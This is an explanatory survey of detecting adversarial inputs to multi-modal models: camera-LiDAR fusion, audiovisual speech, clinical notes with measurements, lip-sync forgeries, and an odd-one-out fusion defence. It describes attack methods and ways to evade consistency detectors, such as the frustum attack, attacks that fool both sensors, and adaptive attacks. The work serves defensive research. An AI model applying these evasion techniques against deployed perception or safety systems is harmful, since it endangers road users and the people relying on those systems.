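# Detecting adversarial inputs to multi-modal models: cross-modal consistency checks, their alternatives, and why so little has been published

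## Multi-modal models, adversarial inputs and how detectors are scored

A multi-modal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, sound, text or depth measurements. Self-driving cars use such models to combine camera and laser data, speech recognisers use them to combine a voice with the speaker's lip movements, and chatbots use them to answer questions about pictures. An attacker can make many of these models give a wrong output by altering an input slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Detection means trying to catch the altered input before the system acts on that output. A natural approach is to compare the modalities and raise an alarm when they are inconsistent.

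### Fusion models

A self-driving vehicle might use a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, to detect a car standing on the road ahead. The camera produces a dense grid of colour values, which gives the car's direction but not its distance (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*). The LiDAR produces a sparse cloud of points, each with a three-dimensional position, but captures little of the car's colour or texture. A fusion model combines features or predictions from both sensors into one output, here a box around the car.

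Designs differ in where they combine the two streams. Early fusion joins the raw data, or something close to it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) projected the LiDAR points onto the camera image, filled the gaps by interpolation, and gave the network an image with five channels instead of three. Middle fusion runs the streams through separate layers first and merges the resulting features partway through the network. In the network of *Optimal Sensor Data Fusion Architecture for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2018), camera and LiDAR data pass through three separate convolutional blocks each, then share every block from the fourth on. Late fusion keeps the streams apart until close to the output. In its purest form, two complete detectors each draw their own boxes and a rule pairs them up. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026)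 describe the usual rule in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. It projects the LiDAR's three-dimensional box onto the image and accepts the pair if the overlap with the camera's box exceeds a threshold. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Papers name the types of fusion differently. Wang and colleagues apply "late" to a model that merges features just before the final prediction, while Khan and colleagues reserve it for merging finished detections, and *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) uses "deep" where others use "middle". For detecting adversarial inputs, the name matters less than where the merge happens. *Robust Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2019) points out that under late fusion a disturbance in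 one sensor cannot affect the other's features until the two are merged. Until then, a defender can compare two separate readings of the scene. An early-fusion model does not produce separate readings, so the defender has to add a separate model for each sensor.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the clean input, $y$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from $y$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

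$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured. With $p=\infty$, a very common choice, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) formulates the same problem as a minimisation, in which the attacker reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes until one of them scores higher than the correct class.

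Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny changes can fool neural networks because the networks behave in a largely linear way. A linear unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon=0.007$, the shift is 10.5, although no single value has moved perceptibly. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, with a budget of only 0.007, the smallest step of an 8-bit image. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces their picture of a panda that the network labels a gibbon.

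With several modalities the attacker has several changes to choose and a budget for each. In the formulation of Wang and colleagues, for a model with $k$ inputs,

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k} L(f(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_k+\delta_k),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon_i ,$$

with $\delta_i=0$ for every modality that the attacker leaves alone. One shared budget would make no sense, because the units differ: a camera's budget is in steps of pixel intensity and a LiDAR's in metres. When Wang and colleagues trained models on attacked inputs, they allowed 2 steps for the image and 0.3 metres for the position of each LiDAR point. Text fits the scheme badly. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write down a numerical budget for the prompt just as for the image, but in practice researchers tend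 to count edits, and Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, allowed one replaced word per sentence. Wang and colleagues also add a mask that confines the change to part of the input, such as the boxes around cars. That comes closer to an attacker who can paint a car but cannot reach into the camera's memory.

Four algorithms for solving these problems come up again and again:

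- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, moving every input value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss: $x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the total change back into the budget after each one.
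- Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it, repeats the same step-and-project cycle from random starting points inside the budget.
- AutoAttack runs an ensemble of different attacks that need no tuning by hand, which makes results from different laboratories easier to compare.

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial input exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

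A single-source attack changes only one modality, while a multi-source attack changes two or more at once. Most published work is on single-source attacks; Khan and colleagues found that the great majority of their 48 studies attacked only one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses single-source attacks to isolate how damage to one sensor spreads through the model. Yang and colleagues give a more practical reason, that several modalities seldom fail at once when the sensors are not physically linked. They also found that a corrupted modality can outweigh several clean ones, so fusion alone is not a defence.

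The other distinction concerns what the attacker knows. A standard attack targets only the protected model, while an adaptive attack takes the detector into account and tries to fool it too. Villani and colleagues express the difference as an extra constraint on the optimisation problem, requiring that the altered input not trigger the detector. In the road scene, the attacker must find a change that removes the car from the output while keeping camera and LiDAR in agreement. This is harder, but only an adaptive attack tests the detector itself, and many published detectors have failed against such attacks.

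### The idea behind a consistency check

A camera records a car ahead as a patch of pixels, and LiDAR records it as a cluster of points. On clean data, the two readings agree on what is there and roughly where, and an attack on one of them should disturb that agreement. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in models that answer questions about pictures. On harmless inputs, the predictions from text alone and from the image alone are compatible and become stable when the model fuses them, and manipulation disrupts this.

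A consistency check reduces each modality to something comparable (a box, a label or a vector), measures the disagreement, and flags the input when the disagreement is greater than it is for clean inputs. For the car ahead, the measure could be one minus the IoU of the two boxes. A late-fusion system of the kind Khan and colleagues describe already computes the IoU to pair its detections.

The two readings can also come from one modality. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two models that process the same image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines them pixel by pixel. The choice of models matters because an attack carries over more easily between models with similar architectures, and if both readings are wrong in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the attack. Much of the work in the paper therefore goes into selecting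 the pair.

Every check of this kind works only if the modalities are redundant and the attacker has no way to bring them back into agreement.

A cross-modal consistency check needs the modalities to share information about the particular fact under attack. Yeon and colleagues use terms from information theory to distinguish information present in each modality, information that only one holds, and information that appears only when both are read together. A check can directly use only the first kind. A traffic light's colour is in the camera's data but barely, if at all, in the LiDAR's, so comparing the two will not expose a light falsely shown as green.

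Hallyburton and colleagues first simulated a naive attack, in which a laser feeds the LiDAR false points that look like a car on an empty stretch of road. The camera image shows no car there, and fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded against some fusion models. The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real car, nearer or farther along the camera's line of sight. A single camera cannot measure distance, so the image is consistent with a car at 10 metres or at 40, and the two sensors still agree even though the attacker has tampered with only the LiDAR. All eight perception models in the study, five of which used both sensors, were vulnerable to this "frustum attack" (the frustum is the wedge of space that projects onto the car's box in the image).

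The condition on the attacker fails in a different way. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) set out to break the assumption that nobody can attack all the sensors at once. They altered an object's shape, because stickers change its colour but hardly affect a LiDAR, and the effect of lasers on camera-based detectors was unexplored. A 3D-printed traffic cone that looks slightly worn changes both the camera's pixels and the LiDAR's points. In tests on recorded driving scenes, the fused system missed their objects more than 90% of the time. Both sensors then wrongly indicate that the road is clear, so comparing their detections reveals no inconsistency. The attack assumed full knowledge of the fusion algorithm, which the frustum attack does not.

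### Thresholds, alarms and refusals

Modalities can also disagree on clean inputs. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* covers ordinary faults such as a blocked lens, a missing image, and sensors that have drifted out of sync. The scores of clean and attacked inputs therefore overlap, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (or detection rate), which is the share of attacked inputs above the threshold, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs above it.

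Suppose a detector gives three attacked inputs disagreement scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three attacks with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.3 catches all three but also flags one clean input. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. Here the attacked input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, a detector with a high AUC may still do poorly at the very low false positive rates that a working system needs, and two detectors with the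 same AUC may differ widely at those rates.

In most image-classification studies, the system abstains after an alarm, meaning that it refuses to answer. This complicates the usual measure of success, robust accuracy, which is the share of attacked inputs that the system handles correctly, because some papers count a refusal as correct. Villani and colleagues do this when testing a detector that compares an image classifier's answer with that of CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. With the detector added to one undefended classifier, robust accuracy under a standard attack was 91.8%. The system refused 91.8% of the attacked images, so the whole score consists of refusals, and the system classified no attacked images correctly. On clean images, the detector lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.7%, and Villani and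 colleagues treat the 2.1-point difference as the false positive rate. The difference is a lower bound on that rate, because it leaves out clean images that the detector refused but the classifier had already got wrong.

A system that labels photographs can refuse an input without much harm, but a vehicle still has to perceive the road while it is moving. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for both consistency checks and graceful failover, meaning a safe way to carry on when a sensor is no longer trustworthy.

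How often the alarm is right depends on something that neither the AUC nor the two rates contain, namely how common attacks are. Assume one attack in every 10,000 inputs, a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Over a million inputs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| All inputs | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

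Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are real, about 0.18%. Detecting every attack would raise that only to 0.20%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.009%, or one clean input in 11,000. The attack rate in this example is invented, and nobody knows the true rate for road traffic, but attacks are unlikely to be common. A vehicle that ran this check ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

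A defender has three alternatives to detection. Input cleaning transforms or reconstructs every input before the model processes it, to remove any perturbation. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked inputs to classify them correctly. Certification proves that no attack within the budget can change the model's answer for a given input. It is measured by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with such a proof.

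## Comparing two records of the same event: speech with lips, clinical notes with measurements

A video of a person talking records the speech twice, as sound and as mouth movement. Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, used this redundancy to protect a speech recogniser that combines the two. They expected an attacker's noise to weaken the match between voice and lips, so they measured the match with a separate network and treated a poor one as a sign of attack. They called research on such detectors "very limited" and knew of only one for audio, which compares the transcript of a whole recording with transcripts of its parts.

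### How SyncNet scores a clip

The separate network is SyncNet. Chung and Zisserman, in *Out of time* (2016), designed it to find lip-sync errors in television broadcasts, and the detector uses it as follows:

1. Cut the clip into windows of 0.2 seconds, each consisting of five video frames and the matching stretch of sound. SyncNet receives only greyscale crops of the mouth and, for the sound, the power in 13 frequency bands at 20 moments.
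2. Turn the five mouth images into a vector $v$ of 256 numbers, and the sound into a vector $a$ of the same length. The distance $d=\lVert v-a\rVert_2$ measures how badly the two fit.
3. Compare each mouth window with every sound window from one second earlier to one second later, and average the distances over the clip for each time shift.
4. Subtract the smallest of these distances from their median. The result is the confidence score. If voice and lips belong together, one time shift fits much better than the rest and the score is high, about 6 or 7 in examples that Chung and Zisserman give. If they are unrelated, all shifts fit about equally badly and the score is close to zero.
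5. Flag the clip if the score is below a threshold.

As an invented example, suppose the median distance is 13 and the best shift has a distance of 6.5. The score is the difference, 6.5. If an attack raises the best distance to 9 without changing the median, the score drops to 4, and a threshold of 5 would catch it. The score depends on how much better the best shift is than the others, not on which shift it is, so a broadcast whose sound runs slightly ahead of the picture can still score high. This suits an attack detector, since ordinary transmission delays shouldn't set it off.

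SyncNet needs no labelled data. Chung and Zisserman trained it on about 600 hours of BBC news, taking each mouth window with its own sound as a genuine pair. For a false pair they shifted the sound by up to two seconds within the same clip, so that the network had to learn timing and could not simply learn which voice goes with which face. With $y=1$ for a genuine pair, $y=0$ for a false one and $N$ pairs in all, training minimises

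$$E=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_n d_n^2+(1-y_n)\max(m-d_n,\,0)^2\Big].$$

The first term pulls genuine pairs together. The second pushes false pairs apart until their distance reaches the margin $m$.

A single window is weak evidence, partly because people pause while they talk. Using one window, SyncNet found the correct time shift between audio and video in 81% of cases, with any error too small for a viewer to notice. Averaging over the windows in a clip raised this to more than 99%.

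### Results on attacked speech

Ma and colleagues tested the detector on two collections of recordings. Lip Reading in the Wild (LRW) contains 1.16-second BBC clips, each centred on one of 500 words. In GRID, 33 speakers read six-word commands such as "place blue at p one again". The simulated attacker knew the recogniser's parameters and altered both sound and picture (a multi-source attack).

The attacks on LRW were the single-step FGSM and the iterative BIM. They could change each audio sample by up to 256, 512 or 1,024 units, on a scale that runs to about 32,768 in either direction, and each pixel value by a nominal maximum of 4, 8 or 16 levels. Without an attack, the recogniser got 97.2% of the words right. The table shows six of the 18 combinations of attack, audio limit and pixel limit. Image distortion is the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked images.

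| Attack | Audio budget | Pixel budget | Image distortion | Recogniser's accuracy | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,024 | 16 | 3.46 | 10.4% | 0.99 |
| FGSM | 256 | 8 | 1.73 | 34.7% | 0.86 |
| FGSM | 256 | 4 | 0.87 | 38.3% | 0.83 |
| BIM | 1,024 | 16 | 1.66 | 0.0% | 0.90 |
| BIM | 256 | 16 | 1.70 | 0.0% | 0.84 |
| BIM | 256 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.07% | 0.77 |

Across all settings, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 for FGSM and from 0.77 to 0.90 for BIM. The detector did worse against BIM, which was the more damaging attack. BIM reduced the recogniser's accuracy to almost zero at every budget, while FGSM left it between 10% and 38%.

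Ma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the distortion. FGSM changes every value by the full budget at once. BIM recalculates the best direction after each small step, so it does more harm with less noise. The smaller distortion moves SyncNet's two vectors less, so the best time shift still stands out from the others and the attacked clip keeps a score that many clean clips also have.

Two rows of the table support the explanation. At an audio budget of 256, FGSM with a pixel budget of 8 and BIM with a pixel budget of 16 distorted the images by almost the same amount. The detector's AUC was also nearly the same, at 0.86 and 0.84, although the recogniser still got a third of the words right under FGSM and none under BIM. SyncNet appears to respond to the amount of noise and hardly at all to its effect on the recogniser. An attacker who finds a more efficient attack would then cause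 more errors while triggering fewer alarms.

The BIM attacks were also quieter than their nominal budgets suggest. They ran for 5, 10 or 20 steps, depending only on the pixel budget, and each step could change an audio sample by 64 units. With the smallest pixel budget, a sample could therefore change by at most 320 units, even if the audio budget was larger. This explains why the results at that pixel budget were identical for audio budgets of 512 and 1,024. It doesn't explain the whole gap between the attacks, because BIM was still harder to detect at an audio budget of 256, which it could reach in full.

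The highest AUCs also come from attacks that a listener might notice. Raising the audio budget from 256 to 1,024 lifted the AUC for FGSM from 0.83 to 0.98 at the smallest pixel budget. Raising the pixel budget from 4 to 16 lifted it only to 0.90 at the smallest audio budget. Much of the detector's success therefore depends on noise in the sound. Ma and colleagues report that the changes to the picture were imperceptible at every budget, but the changes to the sound became more perceptible as the budget grew.

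On GRID, the attacker tried to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. An attack was fully successful if the output matched the target exactly, and partially successful if fewer than half of the words differed. The detector's AUC was 0.74 to 0.84 for partial attacks and 0.83 to 0.90 for full ones, which were easier to detect because they needed more distortion. Full attacks also often failed, with success rates ranging from 2% with the smallest distortion budgets to 77% with the largest. The partial attack was the better choice for the attacker. With an audio budget of 1,024 and a pixel budget of 4, it succeeded 99% of the time, and the detector's AUC was 0.79.

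Ma and colleagues also chose a threshold on validation data and applied it to new clips. For BIM, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 0.71 to 0.82 when averaged over attacked and clean clips. They don't report a detection rate at a low false positive rate, so it is unclear how many attacks a system would miss if it could raise only a few false alarms.

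All of these attacks targeted only the recogniser, not SyncNet. The attacker changed both modalities without trying to keep them consistent, so these are standard attacks in the terms used above. SyncNet is also a neural network with gradients, so an attacker who knew about the detector could include its confidence score in the optimisation. Ma and colleagues did not test such an adaptive attack.

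### Clinical notes and measurements

A hospital record also describes one event in two forms, but they overlap much less. *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2020) compared the text of a patient's discharge summary with the patient's measurements. The team, from IBM and Emory University, worried about the text because outside companies often produce it with dictation systems, which gives an attacker a chance to alter it. The attacks targeted Clinical BERT, a language model adapted to medical notes, which predicts from the summary whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

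The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. It included summaries for 34,560 patients, with 2,963 labels for readmission and 48,150 for no readmission. For the second modality, Wang, Park and colleagues used 90 measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory values, from the last 120 hours before discharge, and trained another network to predict readmission from those alone. Neither model predicted readmission well, with an AUC of 0.77 for the text and 0.65 for the measurements.

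Their detector, MATCH, takes a vector of features from the last layer before the output in each model. The two vectors are not directly comparable, so a small projection network for each modality maps them into a common space. Write $F_1(m_1)$ and $F_2(m_2)$ for the features of the text and the measurements, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the projections. Training on clean records makes the projected vectors as similar as possible, and the detector then flags a record if

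$$\lVert p_1(F_1(m_1))-p_2(F_2(m_2))\rVert_2>\delta .$$

The defender sets $\delta$ by deciding what share of clean records should pass.

Unlike SyncNet, MATCH learns only from pairs that belong together. As written, its training objective would be perfectly satisfied if both projections sent every patient to the same point, which would make them useless for detection. SyncNet's false pairs rule this out, but Wang, Park and colleagues describe no equivalent safeguard. Their detector does better than chance, so training evidently didn't reach this solution, but little in the objective forces the projections to preserve what distinguishes one patient from another.

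The experiments used two attacks on the text. Text-FGM follows the gradient in the space of word vectors, then substitutes the nearest real word. DeepWordBug needs no gradient and misspells important words by swapping, replacing or deleting characters. Each attack was limited to changing at most 4%, 8% or 16% of the words. At the 8% limit, Text-FGM succeeded almost 80% of the time.

At the 16% level, MATCH detected more than 60% of the Text-FGM attacks while flagging about 20% of clean records. For DeepWordBug, it detected more than 60% of attacks with a false positive rate of 30%. Smaller changes were harder to detect, as they were for speech. The paper also reports nearly perfect detection of DeepWordBug when a spell-checker filters the records first, but the spell-checker probably accounts for most of that result. It helps little against Text-FGM, which inserts correctly spelled words.

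Wang, Park and colleagues then compared MATCH with adversarial training. Since the model has only two possible answers, they reversed its prediction whenever MATCH raised an alarm. Accuracy on clean summaries was 67.2%. With 16% of the words changed by Text-FGM, it was 40.7% without a defence, 43.5% with adversarial training and 52.5% with MATCH. With 4% changed, adversarial training did slightly worse than no defence (47.1% against 48.3%), while MATCH reached 52.2%. Both MATCH results are only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison also omits MATCH's effect on clean records, where false alarms would reverse many correct predictions.

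IBM applied for a patent on the method in April 2020, seven months before the paper appeared. The application, *Using multimodal model consistency to detect adversarial attacks* (Molloy, Park and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of an attacker who changes the prediction by replacing "today" with "tonight" in a summary. No heart rate or laboratory value contradicts "tonight". The detector can catch the change only if the new word moves the text model's features far from those of the measurements, because it compares the two models' features and does not check facts. When the features overlap as little as they do here, they will often disagree for clean records too, which may be why the false positive rates are so high.

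A patent application for the same method, published in May 2024, names Molloy, Park and colleagues (2024) as inventors. They justify relying on the measurements by calling it "not realistic" for an attacker to change several modalities, but neither the application nor the paper by Wang, Park and colleagues tests this. The paper cites earlier attacks on numerical health records, so the measurements are not safe in principle, although changing the notes and measurements in a coordinated way could require access to two separate systems.

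### Forged speech that stays in sync

Researchers also use the match between voice and lips to expose forged videos, but a detector that does well against forgeries may do badly against adversarial perturbations, and vice versa, because the two threats differ. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, require an adversarial perturbation to escape human notice, so a person who plays the attacked clip still hears and sees the original words. A forgery is meant to deceive people. It replaces what the speaker appears to say, has no perturbation budget, and can do harm even if no model makes a mistake.

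Forgeries are still relevant to the limits of synchrony because their makers optimise it directly, unlike the attacker in the speech experiments. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) presents Wav2Lip, which redraws the mouth in a video to fit new speech. During training, a modified SyncNet with fixed weights measured how well the voice and lips matched, and the generator was penalised for any mismatch it detected.

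Prajwal and colleagues then scored Wav2Lip's output with the public version of SyncNet, which had learned from different data and played no part in training Wav2Lip. The forgeries had higher average confidence than real videos on two collections, LRW (7.49 against 6.93) and LRS3 (7.89 against 7.59). On a third, LRS2, real videos scored slightly higher (7.84 against 7.79). A detector that flags low confidence would therefore have no useful signal against these forgeries. The results show that training against one synchrony network can also produce high scores on another. They don't prove that a small perturbation could do the same, because Wav2Lip can redraw the whole mouth.

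In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether any usable mismatch remains after such repair. They built a benchmark, SyncSpeech, from LRS3 videos. In some forgeries they replaced only the sound, and in others they also used Wav2Lip to redraw the mouth. The new speech came from the same speaker in some forgeries and from someone else in others, because if it always came from someone else, a detector could succeed just by noticing that the voice doesn't suit the face. The test set contains 320 real and 1,280 forged videos.

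Their detector, C-MIND, compares voice and mouth frame by frame. For each moment $t$ it forms

$$c_t=[\,a_t;\;v_t;\;a_t\odot v_t;\;|a_t-v_t|\,],$$

which joins the sound vector $a_t$, the mouth vector $v_t$, their element-by-element product and their absolute difference. It then summarises these over time and classifies the video as real or forged. Unlike SyncNet, C-MIND learned from examples of what it had to detect, 20,000 forged videos alongside 20,000 real ones.

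C-MIND's accuracy averaged 95.8% across the real videos and the four kinds of forgery, with an AUC of 0.994. The hardest kind combined Wav2Lip with the speaker's own voice. C-MIND recognised 93.4% of those forgeries, while a group of ten human viewers recognised 35%.

The frame-by-frame comparison was essential. A version that summarised each modality over the whole clip before comparing them averaged 54.3%. It caught about 83% of the Wav2Lip videos but just 6% of those in which only the sound was new. The pictures in that second group are unaltered, so the main clue is the mismatch between sound and picture, which this version evidently missed. It probably caught the Wav2Lip videos by detecting traces that the generator leaves in the image.

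Such traces may also have helped the full detector. Zong and colleagues tested it on 627 forgeries from Video-Retalking, a generator absent from the training data, and it recognised 82.8% of them. They conclude that the signal still depends on the generator. They did not test compressed video or noisy sound, both of which are common online.

For comparison, Zong and colleagues ran their own reproduction of SyncNet on the same videos. It flagged about 80% of the forgeries of each kind, but it also flagged 74.4% of the real videos. Forgeries with well-synchronised lips cannot fully explain this poor result, because SyncNet did no better when only the sound was new and the lips had not been altered to match. Prajwal and colleagues had found that the public SyncNet separated such cases clearly, with an average confidence of 7.0 for real videos and 2.0 for videos paired with random speech. The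 reproduction, its threshold or the short two-second clips may partly explain the difference, so the result is poor evidence of how well synchrony checks work in general.

A forger who optimises the match between lips and voice may neglect other relations, such as the one between lip movements and head pose. The detector in *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) compares these two and can work without the sound. It averaged an AUC of 0.974 across ten generators, all represented in its training data. It did slightly worse on SadTalker, which tends to keep the head almost still, leaving little head movement to compare with the lips.

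## Finding the one modality that disagrees with the rest

The detectors for speech and clinical notes compare two records and can only raise an alarm. With a third record, a system may identify the wrong one, ignore it and answer from the other two. Yang and colleagues at MIT, Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University built a fusion model that does this. They first measured how much damage an attack on a single source does to a fusion model without such a defence.

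### One attacked modality can outweigh two clean ones

The experiments covered three tasks, each with three modalities:

- In EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, the model names the action in a clip as a verb and a noun. It uses the video frames, the sound, and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next.
- In KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, it draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Its inputs are a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR, and a second depth map estimated from a stereo pair of images.
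- In CMU-MOSI, it decides whether a speaker in a filmed movie review is positive or negative, using text, sound and video.

An ordinary fusion model, which joins the features of the three modalities and passes them to a few final layers, identified the correct verb in 59.0% of clean EPIC-Kitchens clips. When the attacker changed any one modality with ten steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 0.1% or 0.2%. Averaging the outputs of three separate models did not help, as accuracy fell from 56.8% to at most 0.4%. The attacker did not need to know how the model combined its inputs. When Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on a model that used only one modality and fed them to the fusion model alongside two clean inputs, verb accuracy was at most 1.5%.

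Two clean modalities fail to outvote the attacked one because fusion models add scores instead of taking a majority vote. In an invented example, three modalities give the correct verb leads of 2, 3 and 2 points over its nearest rival, for a total lead of 7. If an attack turns the first modality's lead of 2 into a deficit of 8, the total becomes −3 and the rival wins, although the other two modalities still favour the correct verb. There is no limit on the deficit one modality can contribute, and many tiny changes to its input can add up to a large change in its score.

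Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, make this precise for a model that joins the features of two modalities and applies a linear classifier. The lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $j$ is

$$h_y-h_j=c^{(1)}\zeta^{(1)}+c^{(2)}\zeta^{(2)}+\beta .$$

Here $\zeta^{(m)}$ is the margin of modality $m$, meaning how far its features lie on the correct side of its own boundary between the two classes. The factor $c^{(m)}$ is the weight the classifier gives that margin, and $\beta$ is a constant. Let $\tau^{(1)}$ be the most that the first margin can change per unit of change in the input. An attack on the first modality alone can then succeed only if

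$$\lVert\delta_1\rVert_2\;\ge\;\frac{c^{(1)}\zeta^{(1)}+c^{(2)}\zeta^{(2)}+\beta}{c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)}} .$$

The clean modality adds a fixed amount to the numerator. If the attacked modality is both heavily weighted and fragile, the denominator is large and a small perturbation may be enough. According to Yang, Wei and colleagues, training tends to produce this situation because a model that can already answer from one modality learns little from the others. The model gives its preferred modality a large weight even if that modality is fragile. The inequality gives a perturbation size below which no attack works, but it does not prove that an attack just above that size will succeed.

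Counting votes would limit the harm but waste information. On clean EPIC-Kitchens clips, models that used only the frames, only the motion or only the sound identified the correct verb 39.6%, 53.2% and 40.7% of the time, respectively. If the attacked modality always votes for a wrong verb, the correct verb gets a majority only when both clean modalities are right, which can happen in at most 41% of clips.

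Averaging does protect a model when its inputs are nearly interchangeable. In a separate test on UCF-101, another collection of action videos, Yang and colleagues treated a few frames of one video as separate inputs and attacked a single frame. When a late-fusion model averaged its outputs over five frames, its accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 67.0%. With two frames, it fell from 72.4% to 46.9%. The accuracy of an early-fusion model with five frames fell from 70.9% to 22.5%. When the inputs mix early, the attacked frame also distorts the features that the network computes from the clean ones.

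### How the odd-one-out network works

The defence starts from a fusion model that already works on clean data and has a separate feature extractor for each of its $k$ modalities. Yang and colleagues freeze these extractors and replace the layer that combines their outputs $z_1,\dots,z_k$. The new part works in three steps:

1. A small network $o$, the odd-one-out network, reads all the features and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. The first $k$ are the probabilities that modality 1, 2 and so on is the attacked one. The last is the probability that all of them are clean.
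2. In parallel, $k+1$ small fusion networks $e_1,\dots,e_{k+1}$ each combine the features. The network $e_i$ leaves out modality $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ uses everything.
3. The model adds up the results, weighted by the probabilities, and passes the sum to its remaining layers:

$$z_{\text{output}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(\mathbf z)_i\,e_i(\mathbf z).$$

For features with a layout in space or time, such as those of an image, the same networks run separately at every position.

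Each training step uses one clean example and $k$ attacked versions of it, one for each modality. Let $q_0$ be the probability that the odd-one-out network gives to "all clean" on the clean example, and $q_i$ the probability it gives to modality $i$ on the version with an attack on modality $i$. The network minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training data:

$$\ell_{\text{odd}}=-\log q_0-\log q_1-\dots-\log q_k .$$

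Each term is small when the network gives a high probability to the right output. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The fusion networks train to give the correct answer on the clean example and all $k$ attacked ones at the same time. The attacks are recomputed against the current version of the whole model, so the method is a form of adversarial training restricted to the fusion stage. This meant training only 3.3% of the model's parameters on KITTI, but about 65% on EPIC-Kitchens because the new fusion part there is larger than the extractors.

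In this invented example, a system uses three modalities: camera, LiDAR depth and stereo depth. An attacker has altered the camera image to hide a car. To keep the arithmetic simple, each fusion network outputs one number, positive for "car" and negative for "no car".

| Fusion network | Output | Weight if the attack is recognised | Weight if it is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the camera | +4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
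| Leaves out LiDAR depth | −6 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Leaves out stereo depth | −5 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Uses all three | −4 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum | | +3.13 | −3.35 |

The model finds the car with the first set of weights but not with the second. Even with the first set, the altered image affects the result through the three networks that include it, which have a combined weight of 0.10. To hide the car, an attacker would have to push those networks' average output below −36 or shift the weights, and an attacker who knows the defence can try both.

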